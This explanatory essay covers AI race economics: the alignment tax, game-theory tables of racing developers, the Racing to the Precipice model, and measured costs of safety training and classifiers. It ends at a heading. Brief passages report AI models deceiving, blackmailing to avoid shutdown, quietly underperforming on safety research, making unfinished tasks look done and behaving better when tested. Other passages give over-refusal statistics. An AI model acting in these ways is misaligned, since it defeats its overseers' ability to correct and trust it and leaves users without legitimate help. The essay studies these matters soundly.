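# AI races when alignment methods exist but cost performance

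## What does it mean for alignment to carry a cost in a race?

Alignment means making an AI system reliably do what its developer or owner intends. Most writing on the subject is about whether researchers will find methods that work. But even if reliable methods exist and every competitor knows them, using them may mean giving up speed, money or capability. A company or state in a race, where arriving first brings a large advantage, must then decide whether to use them.

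*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) uses a narrow technical definition in which an aligned system tries to do what its designers or users want, while a misaligned one has goals that differ from those its designers meant it to have. An aligned system can still fail because it misreads an instruction or lacks the skill, but that is a failure of competence. The definition also doesn't require good goals, so an AI that faithfully plans a coup for the general who owns it is aligned in this sense.

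### Accidents and misuse

AI can do great harm by accident, when a system does something nobody intended, or through misuse, when someone uses a system to cause harm on purpose. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, considered these two categories too narrow and added structural risks, such as AI destabilizing nuclear deterrence, which can arise without a malfunction or anyone intending harm. A race that pushes everyone to hurry is a structural risk.

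*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) divides accidents further into misalignment and mistakes. A misaligned system knowingly acts against its developer's intent, for instance by giving confident answers that it knows to be wrong. A system makes a mistake when it does not know that it is acting against that intent, as when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line, unaware that the line needs maintenance. The paper defines misuse as a user acting against the developer's wishes, such as a hacker who gets an AI's help in attacking critical infrastructure. This definition suits a company worried about its customers, but it leaves out a developer who intends the harm or a government that commands the developer, and a rival state may worry about both.

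Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider a system far better than humans at virtually all intellectual work. A misaligned system of this kind may seek power for its own ends, while the people who control an aligned one may use it to take power themselves. They point out that deliberate misuse depends on alignment, since nobody can build a dictatorship with a system that ignores orders. They describe this as a trade-off that varies with the method and the setting, not a provable dilemma, and they admit that the argument about power-seeking AI is partly speculative. The trade-off matters for a race because solving alignment would remove the danger of misaligned systems but leave the danger of misuse, and might make misuse easier.

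### The alignment tax

The cost of alignment is usually called the *alignment tax*. According to Wiktionary's *alignment tax*, the first recorded use was in a talk that Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave in San Francisco in August 2019, and Christiano credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Christiano described a tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and having one that is competent. He called the tax "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". Christiano (2019), *AI alignment landscape*, includes the slides. In a comment there, the researcher Rohin Shah remarked that the tax applies only to alignment, so it excludes what a developer spends on making the system more competent.

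*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) defines the safety tax, also called the alignment tax, as the marginal cost of deploying an aligned system over an equivalent unaligned one. *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on LessWrong, a forum for AI risk, explains that nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system if there is no tax, while at the maximum tax, aligning a system destroys all its performance, leaving a choice between unaligned AI and no AI. The entry also gives Christiano's two responses to a tax between these extremes, which are to find the will to accept it or to do research that reduces it.

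Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI at the time, divided the alignment tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). A performance tax is a loss in what the model can do. Leike measures it by how much extra computation the aligned model needs, each time it runs, to match the unaligned model's score on a capability. A model that must always write two answers and keep the better one has a performance tax of 100%. A development tax is the effort and expense of the alignment work, including researchers' time, computing power and pay for human raters. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a raw pretrained model into one aligned enough to release.

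These costs affect competitors differently. Leike thought that most of the development cost does not grow with the size of the model, so it matters less as a developer spends more on training. A performance tax applies every time a customer uses the model, and he thought even 10% might be prohibitive in a market where customers can easily switch suppliers. He could imagine accepting a tax of ten or even a hundred times for AI systems that do alignment research inside a laboratory, because they have no customers to lose. Delay still matters, because someone has to slow capability development if alignment work falls behind. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* similarly distinguishes performance, cost and date. As an example, it rates training state-of-the-art AI to hold human values as very competitive on performance, fairly competitive on cost and poor on date. In a race to be first,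 a method that is ready too late could fail even if it performs well and costs little.

The tax can also be negative. Leike reported that most of OpenAI's customers preferred a model trained to follow instructions over raw models of similar size. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people will buy unless they are safe as well as capable. When buyers can see the safety and want it, competition gives companies a reason to provide it. That incentive is weaker when buyers cannot see the safety or when its benefits go mostly to other people.

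### Why a company would underpay

Leike's example of competitive pressure is DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with cautious safeguards that blocked some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safeguards and spread more widely. He warned that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in other ways, and the example concerns content restrictions rather than catastrophic risks. Catastrophic risks add a further problem, because the company that makes its system safer bears the whole alignment tax, while everyone, including its rivals, benefits from an averted disaster. Economists call such a side effect on others an externality, and expect people to buy too little of anything that benefits others in this way. Jensen and colleagues make the same point about AI: developers who do not bear the full risk have a reason to move money from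 safety to performance.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, models the race as a game between two countries. The game works equally well for two companies, here called Oak and Pine. Each either accepts the alignment tax or skips the safety work to go faster. The winner gets 10 and the loser gets 0. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accepts the tax, its chance falls to 0.2. If either skips the safety work, both bear an expected loss from disaster, set here at 1. Oak's payoff comes first in each cell.

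| | Pine pays | Pine skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Oak pays** | 5, 5 | 1, 7 |
| **Oak skips** | 7, 1 | 4, 4 |

If Pine uses the safety method, Oak gets 5 by using it too, or 7 by skipping it (an 80% chance of 10, less 1 for the disaster risk). If Pine skips it, Oak gets 1 by using it and 4 by skipping it. Oak does better by skipping whatever Pine does, and Pine's position is identical, so both skip and get 4 where both could have had 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both skipping is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing its own choice alone. When Oak alone skips, it gains 2 and Pine loses 4, which is the externality. Both companies know the safety method and would prefer that both use it, so the result doesn't require ignorance or recklessness.

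### When restraint can hold

Now let the companies expect a worse disaster, with a loss of 4 to each instead of 1, and leave everything else alone.

| | Pine pays | Pine skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Oak pays** | 5, 5 | −2, 4 |
| **Oak skips** | 4, −2 | 1, 1 |

If Pine uses the alignment method, Oak now prefers to use it too, for a payoff of 5 rather than 4. If Pine skips it, Oak still prefers to skip it, for 1 rather than −2. The game therefore has two equilibria, one where both companies use the method and one where both skip it, and both companies prefer the first. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Oak is no longer tempted to skip the method when Pine uses it, but it needs assurance that Pine will. In the RAND model, the game becomes a stag hunt at the point where the disaster loss equals the extra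 expected prize from being the only one to skip, which with these numbers is 0.3 × 10 = 3.

The tables assume that one company skipping alignment does as much damage as two, which is debatable. If each company that skips adds its own loss of 4, so that everyone loses 8 when both skip, the result changes again. When Pine skips, Oak gets −2 by using the alignment method and −3 by skipping it, so Oak uses it whatever Pine does. How much the danger grows with each additional careless developer is an empirical question.

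*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay by a philosophy teacher, works with the probability of disaster instead. Each side chooses whether to build a superintelligent AI or pause, which is a larger step than skipping a safety method. Winning with an aligned system is worth W, losing to one is worth −W, and disaster is worth −D to both sides. If neither builds, both get zero. A side that builds alone expects (1 − q)W − qD, where q is the chance that the winner loses control of its system. This is worse than a mutual pause once q exceeds W/(W + D). The threshold is 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is ninety-nine times as bad. The essay notes that some company heads, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk, have publicly put the risk at 10% or more, and concludes that an agreement to pause is feasible as far as the game theory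 goes.

That conclusion depends on the ratio, which a commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reasonably questioned. A leader who expects superintelligence to save him from ageing and death may value winning about as much as he dreads disaster, which would raise the threshold to 50%.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of the disaster does not matter once a race is under way. Ruin is global, so a company faces the same expected loss from it whether it deploys first or waits, and the ruin term cancels when one payoff is subtracted from the other. The tables above show the same effect when Pine skips, since Oak then gains 3 by skipping too, whether the loss from disaster is 1 or 4. Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given, whereas Abraham and colleagues let both sides choose at the outset. His result also requires the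 rival to deploy just as early and just as dangerously whatever the first company does. If one side's restraint would slow the other, the ruin term no longer cancels. The dispute therefore depends more on what each competitor believes about the others than on how bad the catastrophe would be.

### The competitors, and two questions

The main American companies competing in late 2026 are OpenAI, which develops the GPT models behind ChatGPT; Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI staff and develops Claude; Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini; Meta, which owns Facebook and builds its own models; and Musk's xAI. According to Tan, Musk presented xAI as a corrective to rivals whose systems he considered misaligned. China's developers include DeepSeek and Alibaba. The governments of the United States and China also compete. They are the players in the RAND model, where each can shift its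 companies' resources away from reducing risk.

People inside the companies describe their position much as it appears in the tables. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, among them Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement describes every company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research, and asks the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing down. This is good evidence of how insiders see the pressure, but it doesn't show that any of them has skipped a safety method that works.

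The first table gives a reason to expect companies to skip an alignment method, but the temptation shrinks as the alignment tax falls. If the careful company's chance of winning rose from 0.2 to 0.45, as it might with a much smaller tax, skipping alone would add only 0.5 to the expected prize, less than the disaster loss of 1. Even the milder table would then become a stag hunt.

Removing the fear of misalignment could calm the race or intensify it. It could calm the race because some developers race on the belief that their rivals are careless. Tan measures that motive as the loss from ruin multiplied by the difference between a developer's own chance of a safe outcome and its rival's, which is zero if everyone uses the same reliable method. But fear also holds competitors back. In the build-or-pause game, if winning is worth 10 and disaster means a loss of 90, reducing the chance of disaster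 from 20% to 5% raises the payoff from building alone from −10 to 5. Two sides that would each have paused if sure the other would pause now both build.

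## How much do known safety methods cost?

The more a safety method costs, the more tempting it is to skip. Researchers have measured some of these costs, mostly for training language models to refuse harmful requests. Refusal training counts as alignment because it makes the model do what the developer intends, but it protects mainly against customers who want to misuse the model. There are far fewer measurements for methods meant to keep a very capable system from pursuing its own goals.

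### Capability lost in training

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Developers typically train it first on problems that reward careful reasoning, then on safety. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how safety training affects reasoning. They trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, on 1,000 harmful questions with example answers. In one version of the data, DirectRefusal, every answer was a short stock thought followed by a flat refusal. In the other, SafeChain, the answers included long chains of thought.

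After safety training with DirectRefusal, the model gave harmful answers to 0.8% of harmful test questions, down from 60.4%. Its average accuracy on three mathematics and science tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%. The underlying model had scored 40.8% before any reasoning training, so ten minutes of safety training on eight processors more than erased the accuracy gained from reasoning training. Safety training with SafeChain lowered accuracy only to 56.3%, but the model still gave harmful answers to 30.8% of the harmful questions.

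Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training in this way. But another model in their study, LIMO32B, lost 8 points on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, after SafeChain training and became no safer. That result doesn't fit their conclusion well, because a poor method can reduce capability without improving safety. The training was also crude, since it included no reasoning problems to preserve what the model had learned.

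Later work suggests that much of the loss came from how the models were trained for safety. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that accuracy fell because the safety examples were written by other models, in a style unfamiliar to the model being trained. They had the model reword each example before training on it. On s1.1-7B, a smaller relative, the reworded DirectRefusal data lowered accuracy by 9 points instead of 39, while the average share of safe answers was 96.3% instead of 99.5%. Ten examples were enough to produce refusals, which suggests that the model could already recognize harmful requests and needed little training to refuse them.

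Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, tried to design a training method that avoids the tax, which they define as the drop in a model's average score on harmless reasoning problems, counted as zero if the score rises. The method trains on safety and reasoning problems together. Each training step changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Call the step that improves safety *s* and the step that improves reasoning *r*. If the dot product s·r is negative, the safety step would damage reasoning, so the method replaces it with s − (s·r / r·r) r, which removes the part of *s* that points against *r*. For example, if a safety step goes 3 units perpendicular to *r* and 1 unit against it, the method keeps the 3 and drops the 1. The protection is approximate, because small errors add up over many steps.

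The table gives average capability scores before and after safety training. The tests differ between models, so scores can be compared only within a row. The DeepSeek-R1 scores come from a single test of general knowledge, MMLU.

| Model | Safety training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 63.4 | 32.5 |
| s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 63.4 | 56.3 |
| s1.1-7B | DirectRefusal | 57.8 | 18.5 |
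| s1.1-7B | DirectRefusal, reworded | 57.8 | 48.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | SAVeR² | 65.5 | 64.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | SAVeR² | 73.4 | 73.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 671B | SAVeR² | 86.6 | 85.3 |

By this measure the tax has nearly vanished, and *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) likewise reports safer reasoning on three models without a substantial loss. But some of the loss now appears as refusals of harmless requests. The original DeepSeek model refused 4.67% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. After SAVeR² training it refused 47.67%, and extra training on harmless prompts lowered that to 22.33%. The capability scores in the table apparently belong to the version without the extra training, since its safety scores exactly match those in the table. Sun and colleagues therefore show that a model can keep its reasoning or reduce its false refusals, but it's less clear that one model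 did both. According to *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026), it is still poorly understood why models refuse harmless requests even when every training example is correctly labeled.

### Computing cost and refused work

Companies also place safeguards around a finished model. Anthropic's classifiers are separate systems that check conversations for dangerous content, such as help with chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the original version cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, from 86% to 4.4%, but raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in computing costs alone was more than twice the 10% that worried Leike, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) acknowledges that these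 costs "limited the deployment viability" of the system.

Anthropic's newer safety system for Claude requires about 1% more computing. A lightweight probe reads the activity inside Claude as it generates text and screens every conversation. Only suspicious conversations go to a stronger, more compute-intensive classifier. Over a month of real traffic, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. Anthropic says it resists attack better than the old system. These are the company's own figures, but they show how fast engineers can reduce the overhead of a safety method once they have a reason to work on it.

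The average performance loss from a safety method can hide much larger losses for some users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the original system wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, but 26.05% of the harder ones in GPQA. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes.

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, shows the same pattern on a larger scale. It is a public version of Mythos, a model Anthropic had held back from general release because it was so good at hacking. Safety checks divert requests about biology and cybersecurity to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* calls the checks "deliberately conservative" and says that harmless technical work sometimes triggers them. At launch, even the question "What is protein?" triggered them, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most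 locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 in two ways. When the older model answered the diverted questions, Fable 5 scored 75.14% overall and 93.18% on GPQA. When Vals counted diverted questions as failures, the overall score fell only to 74.92%, but the GPQA score fell to 55.56%. A customer who writes ordinary software would hardly notice the safeguards, while a biologist might find the product much worse. The real loss on GPQA is smaller than this 38-point drop, since the older model does answer the diverted questions. Anthropic has since reduced the loss further by diverting biology requests to the newer Claude Opus 5, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

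Testing one model under both strict and loose safeguards gives a cleaner comparison. Kelly, on the blog of the software vendor Waxell, reports that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of computer tasks, while Mythos 5.1, the same model under the looser safeguards that Anthropic allows trusted customers, scored 60.9%. A loss of about five points matters commercially, because companies advertise smaller leads.

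Refusing more often doesn't always make a model safer. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how often Claude models refused to screen biological sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the harmless sequences, while Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% of the toxins and only 6.6% of the harmless ones. So how much usefulness a model loses for a given level of caution depends heavily on how well it distinguishes toxins from harmless sequences.

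Some losses in performance are harder to see. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra did less than users asked on some safety research without telling them, possibly as a side effect of safety training. Developers may also give up some speed or performance to keep a model's written reasoning open to inspection.

### Can alignment pay for itself?

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 essay, argues that alignment can make a system more capable. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the answers people prefer when they compare several. GPT-4 was both safer and far more useful after this training. Every leading company adopted RLHF, and the essay attributes this more to competition than to fear of catastrophe.

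A commenter on the essay objected that RLHF does two jobs. It teaches the model to answer questions, which makes it more useful and arguably more dangerous, and it teaches the model to decline dangerous questions, which makes it safer and slightly less useful. A company could do the first and skip the second. This seems right to me as a description of incentives, and the preference of OpenAI's customers for instruction-following models is evidence of demand only for the first. Even training a model to be useful can make it worse at some tasks. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier findings that RLHF weakened translation, reading comprehension and question answering, and that the available remedies left a slight loss.

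Unreliability also costs money. In *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, Gleave (2025) noted that deception and flattery had been severe enough to force developers to withdraw models. A company whose system misbehaves may also have to pause training or delay a release, losing the time it hoped to save.

In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, Rinehart (2026) claims that the pressure to release new models has improved alignment. He relies on Petri, an automated auditor in which one AI model tries to provoke another into deception, sabotage and similar behaviour, and a third scores the result. Over 2025, scores for misaligned behaviour dropped sharply for Anthropic's models, and Google's and OpenAI's models improved too.

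The best evidence for this view comes from *Alignment is not solved* (2026) by Leike, who now leads alignment work at Anthropic. He recalls that early versions of Claude Opus 4 showed record rates of deception, most of which Anthropic corrected before release. The company then added some training examples and prompts to address "agentic misalignment", such as blackmailing people to avoid a shutdown, and the behaviour fell to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. If simple fixes work this well, and customers dislike models that lie and cheat, companies have little to gain from skipping the fixes.

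But this shows only that alignment improved during a race, not that the race caused the improvement. Researchers might have made the same progress under less pressure, and more capable models may be easier to instruct. xAI faced the same competition, yet Rinehart himself calls it "a different story altogether".

Developers also use the scores as a target, so a model may improve faster on the audit than elsewhere, and it may behave better when it recognises a test. Leike thinks test recognition has a minor effect, because Claude Opus 4.5 became both less aware of tests and less misaligned after Anthropic removed one set of training data. He says he can't speak for other companies' models.

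Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* disputes the larger picture. It describes models that try to make tasks look finished, which it attributes mainly to poor reinforcement learning. Competition may be bad at correcting this fault, because customers can't easily tell when work that looks complete isn't. Rinehart's evidence supports a narrower claim, that competition has not stopped companies from fixing faults people notice when the fix requires little sacrifice. It provides little evidence about whether they would make large sacrifices to prevent faults that nobody notices.

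### Spending a limited safety budget

In one simple model, a company adopts the safety methods that reduce risk most per unit of performance lost, up to a limit on the total loss. Suppose the limit is 5% and the chance of disaster without these methods is 20%. Monitoring the system lowers performance by 1% and the chance of disaster by 6 percentage points. Extra testing lowers performance by 2% and the chance by 4 points. Restricting what the system may do lowers performance by 4% and the chance by 3 points. The company adopts monitoring and testing, which together lower performance by 3% and leave a 10% chance of disaster. Adding the restrictions would exceed its limit. If researchers halve the performance loss from the restrictions, or employees persuade the company to raise its limit to 7%, the company can adopt all three methods and the chance falls to 7%.

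This model fits a developer who takes the danger seriously but is rushing because it expects a careless rival to do worse. For such a developer, losing performance is also dangerous. If it has already struck the right balance, a bigger safety budget would raise the total risk, and only methods that sacrifice less performance would help. The model also fits a company whose leaders worry less than its safety staff but will make concessions up to some limit. Employees who are hard to replace can raise that limit, and they know enough to use the concessions well.

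Lost performance is a poor guide to which safety methods a company will adopt when the pressure for safety comes from regulators, the public or staff with a different idea of what is dangerous. The company then adopts whatever satisfies them. It may accept a measure that greatly reduces performance but that outsiders can see, and ignore an effective one that barely reduces performance but that nobody has demanded. In such cases a method's political feasibility, including how easily outsiders can understand it and check that the company uses it, may matter more than how much performance it sacrifices.

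Fable 5 is a small example. At its launch, Anthropic planned to secretly worsen the model's answers to requests that seemed aimed at building frontier language models. After an outcry, it announced within about a day that it would openly send those requests to Opus 4.8 instead, Understanding AI reported. The affected users still get weaker answers, but critics had refused to accept the secrecy.

### Why the cost may change

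Leike describes present work as alignment "on easy mode". People can still understand what models produce, and today's simple fixes depend on this because researchers use that understanding to write training examples and check progress. Once people can no longer understand a system's actions, a developer would be optimising a score that it can't inspect or fully trust. Any methods that work then could cost much more than today's, or less if AI systems take over most of the alignment research, as Leike expects them to.

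Existing safeguards can also reduce a model's usefulness more as its capabilities grow. Fable 5 refuses so many legitimate requests because its underlying model is unusually dangerous. Better classifiers have the opposite effect, and nobody yet knows which effect will be stronger.

Present spending is also a poor guide to what adequate safety would cost. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) agrees that more capable models have been better aligned, but finds the improvement too small for the higher stakes. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks risk is "very elastic to how much people try", and that international coordination and heavy investment could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. If he is right, the alignment tax is low partly because companies are forgoing a good deal of safety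 work that would reduce risk.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that existing studies measure different aspects of the trade-off, and calls for measuring safety, usefulness and fit with people's preferences together. A fair estimate would apply each method to the same model, bring them all to the same level of safety under determined attack, and measure how much extra computing is needed to restore the lost performance. It would include staff costs and delay, and count refusals in specialist work as failures. It would also test current frontier models on long tasks, whereas most of the training experiments above used small models and exam questions.

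Another commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* distinguished how much alignment work hurts a product on average from how much harder it is to build the nearest safe transformative AI than the nearest dangerous one. Alignment work can improve products on average even while that extra difficulty stays large. The extra difficulty may be what matters in a race, because competitors would weigh it when deciding whether to hurry, but no experiment has measured it.

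## What does the "Racing to the Precipice" model show?

In the RAND game, each side either uses the safety method or skips it, but real developers can take precautions to any degree. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models a race in which each team chooses how safe to be. The model suits the case where alignment is solved, because every team can make its AI perfectly safe if it is willing to slow down.

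### The rules of the race

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which represents its talent, money and other resources. Capability is equally likely to take any value from 0 to a maximum µ, and is independent across teams. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

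Safety therefore slows a team down, and µ determines how much that matters. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If µ is 0.5, a team with no capability can beat the most capable team by dropping every precaution while the other takes them all. If µ is 10, dropping precautions seldom changes which team wins, so a high µ resembles a low alignment tax.

Only the winning team's safety level, *s*, affects the chance of disaster. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, in which case every team gets 0. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and each other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

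Other payoffs can be converted to this scale. Enmity is how much more a team values its own success than a rival's, divided by how much more it values its own success than disaster. If a team values its own success at 10, a rival's at 0 and disaster at −10, its enmity is 10/20, or 0.5. If it values disaster at −90 instead, its enmity is 10/100, or 0.1. So a team that dreads disaster more has lower enmity in the model, even if it values a rival's success no more.

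Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium. Teams might reach it gradually, each cutting safety a little in response to the others' cuts. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

### When no team knows its capability

In the first case, a team doesn't know even its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

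Because nothing distinguishes the teams, they all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, the result changes only if that team would otherwise have lost by less than ε. The chance of losing that narrowly is about ε/µ, however many teams there are. In that case, the team's average payoff rises from s(1 − e) to s, a gain of se. The expected gain from the cut is therefore about εse/µ.

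The cut also makes the team's AI more dangerous in the races that it would have won anyway. Those happen with probability 1/n, so the expected loss is ε/n. At the equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en).

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses full safety. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

Suppose there are two teams, with e = 1 and µ = 1. If both choose full safety, each has a 50% chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If one cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected payoff to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. This creates a 6% chance of disaster and lowers the rival's expected payoff to about 0.41. The rival now has a reason to cut too. The cutting stops when both teams reach s = 0.5, where each has an expected payoff of 0.25. A team that then moved to 0.4 would expect 0.238, and one that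 moved to 0.6 would expect 0.243. At s = 0.5, the probability of disaster is 50%, and each team expects half of what it would have if both had chosen full safety.

A team may skimp on safety even though a disaster would leave it with nothing, because it loses only what it would otherwise have had. At e = 1, a team that loses the race gets nothing anyway, so its carelessness can hurt it only in races it would have won, and it ignores the damage to its rival. With less enmity, a rival's success is worth something to the team, so skimping on safety is less attractive. At e = 0.5, the same two teams choose full safety.

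The essay *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* derives a more general rule. A team should move resources from safety to capability only if the proportional fall in its safety, divided by the proportional rise in its chance of winning, is less than the share of the prize's expected value that it loses if its rival wins. At the equilibrium above, cutting safety from 0.5 to 0.49 is a 2% fall and raises the chance of winning by about 2%. When e = 1, a team loses the whole value if its rival wins, so the two effects balance.

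With five teams, safety falls to 0.2 and the probability of disaster rises to 80%. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by as much as before, but the team now wins only one race in five, so it seldom suffers the consequences of its own carelessness.

### When teams know their own capability

If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', safety differs from team to team. A weak team almost never wins, so it gives up almost nothing by dropping its precautions and might just steal a victory. A strong team expects to win and has something to protect. In equilibrium, a team with capability c chooses

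s = c/(en − e + 1),

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams and e = 1, that is half its capability, so a team with c = 0.9 chooses 0.45 and one with c = 0.1 chooses 0.05. The more capable team still wins, because c − s rises with c.

The probability of disaster is the average of 1 − s over all possible winners. Write K for en − e + 1. If µ is less than K, the probability is

1 − (n × µ)/((n + 1) × K),

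and if µ is K or more, it is

Kⁿ/((n + 1) × µⁿ).

With two teams and µ = 1, the better team has an average capability of 2/3. At e = 1, its average safety is therefore 1/3, and the probability of disaster is 67%.

### When everyone knows everything

If all capabilities are public, only the gap Δ between the two strongest teams matters. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. To overtake it, the second team must cut its safety to just below s − Δ, which would give it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking is worthwhile only if s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or s > Δ/e. The leader can therefore be as safe as Δ/e, or fully safe if Δ is at least e, without giving the second team a reason to overtake.

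With two teams, the laggard chooses a safety level 1 − e times the leader's (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*). At e = 1 the laggard takes no precautions. It still loses, but the leader has to cut its own safety enough to stay ahead.

If µ is less than e, the probability of disaster is

1 − µ/(e(n + 1)).

If µ is at least e, the formula has an extra term, (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ). With two teams and e = µ = 1, the average gap is 1/3 and the probability of disaster is 67%, the same as in the private case. The two cases match exactly whenever e = 1 and µ is at most 1.

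In this version of the model, developers can give up some of their lead to make their AI safer. Bostrom (2017) described the same tradeoff without equations in an article on open AI development. A developer with a large lead can use a control method that takes six months to build and test after the AI is ready, or that makes the AI run a hundred times slower. In a tight race, using that method might mean losing the lead to somebody less careful. Bostrom expected openness to tighten the race, since rivals with the same algorithms differ only in their computing power and data.

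### What raises the risk

These are the probabilities of disaster that the formulas give, in percent.

| Teams | Enmity e | µ | Nobody knows capabilities | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 75 | 83 | 83 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50 | 67 | 67 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 33 | 42 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 56 | 42 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 90 | 92 | 92 |
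| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80 | 83 | 83 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60 | 67 | 67 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 72 | 67 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

A higher µ always lowers the risk, because taking risks then gives a team less of an advantage. As µ approaches 0, skill stops mattering, the teams give up all precautions and the probability of disaster approaches 100%. Armstrong and colleagues thought that technology largely determines µ, but that funders could favour approaches to AI in which cutting corners gains a team little.

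Less enmity also lowers the risk. When nobody knows the capabilities, or everybody does, only the ratio µ/e matters, so halving enmity has the same effect as doubling µ. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing technology, agreeing on aims or merging. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows that a binding promise to give away part of the winnings has the same effect on safety as lower enmity.

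In the model, greater fear of disaster also lowers enmity. This conflicts with Tan's argument that the size of a shared catastrophe doesn't matter once a race is under way. The model differs from Tan's argument because the team that wins the race determines the risk itself. The team above that valued disaster at −90 had an enmity of 0.1. With two such teams and µ = 1, the risk is zero if neither team knows any capabilities and about 10% if both teams know both capabilities. But the risk is still 39% if each team knows only its own capability. This is because fear of disaster restrains very weak teams less, since they have little to lose by cutting safety, and slightly stronger teams have to respond.

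Adding teams makes a disaster more likely when no team knows any team's capability, and also when every team knows them all. When each team knows only its own, adding teams raises the risk at low µ but lowers it at high µ. This is because only weak teams take risks at high µ, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. At e = 0.5 and µ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. At e = 1, adding teams lowers the risk only when µ is above about 7.3.

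The most surprising result is that the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues called this an information hazard, meaning that the teams would be better off not knowing. Whether private or public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous depends on the other parameters. With two teams at e = 0.5, public knowledge is safer at µ = 1 and private knowledge is safer at µ = 4. A private race is dangerous when every team is weak, and a public race is dangerous when the top two are close. As µ grows, the chance that all n teams are weak shrinks like 1/µⁿ, while the chance of a close race shrinks only like 1/µ.

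### How far to trust the assumptions

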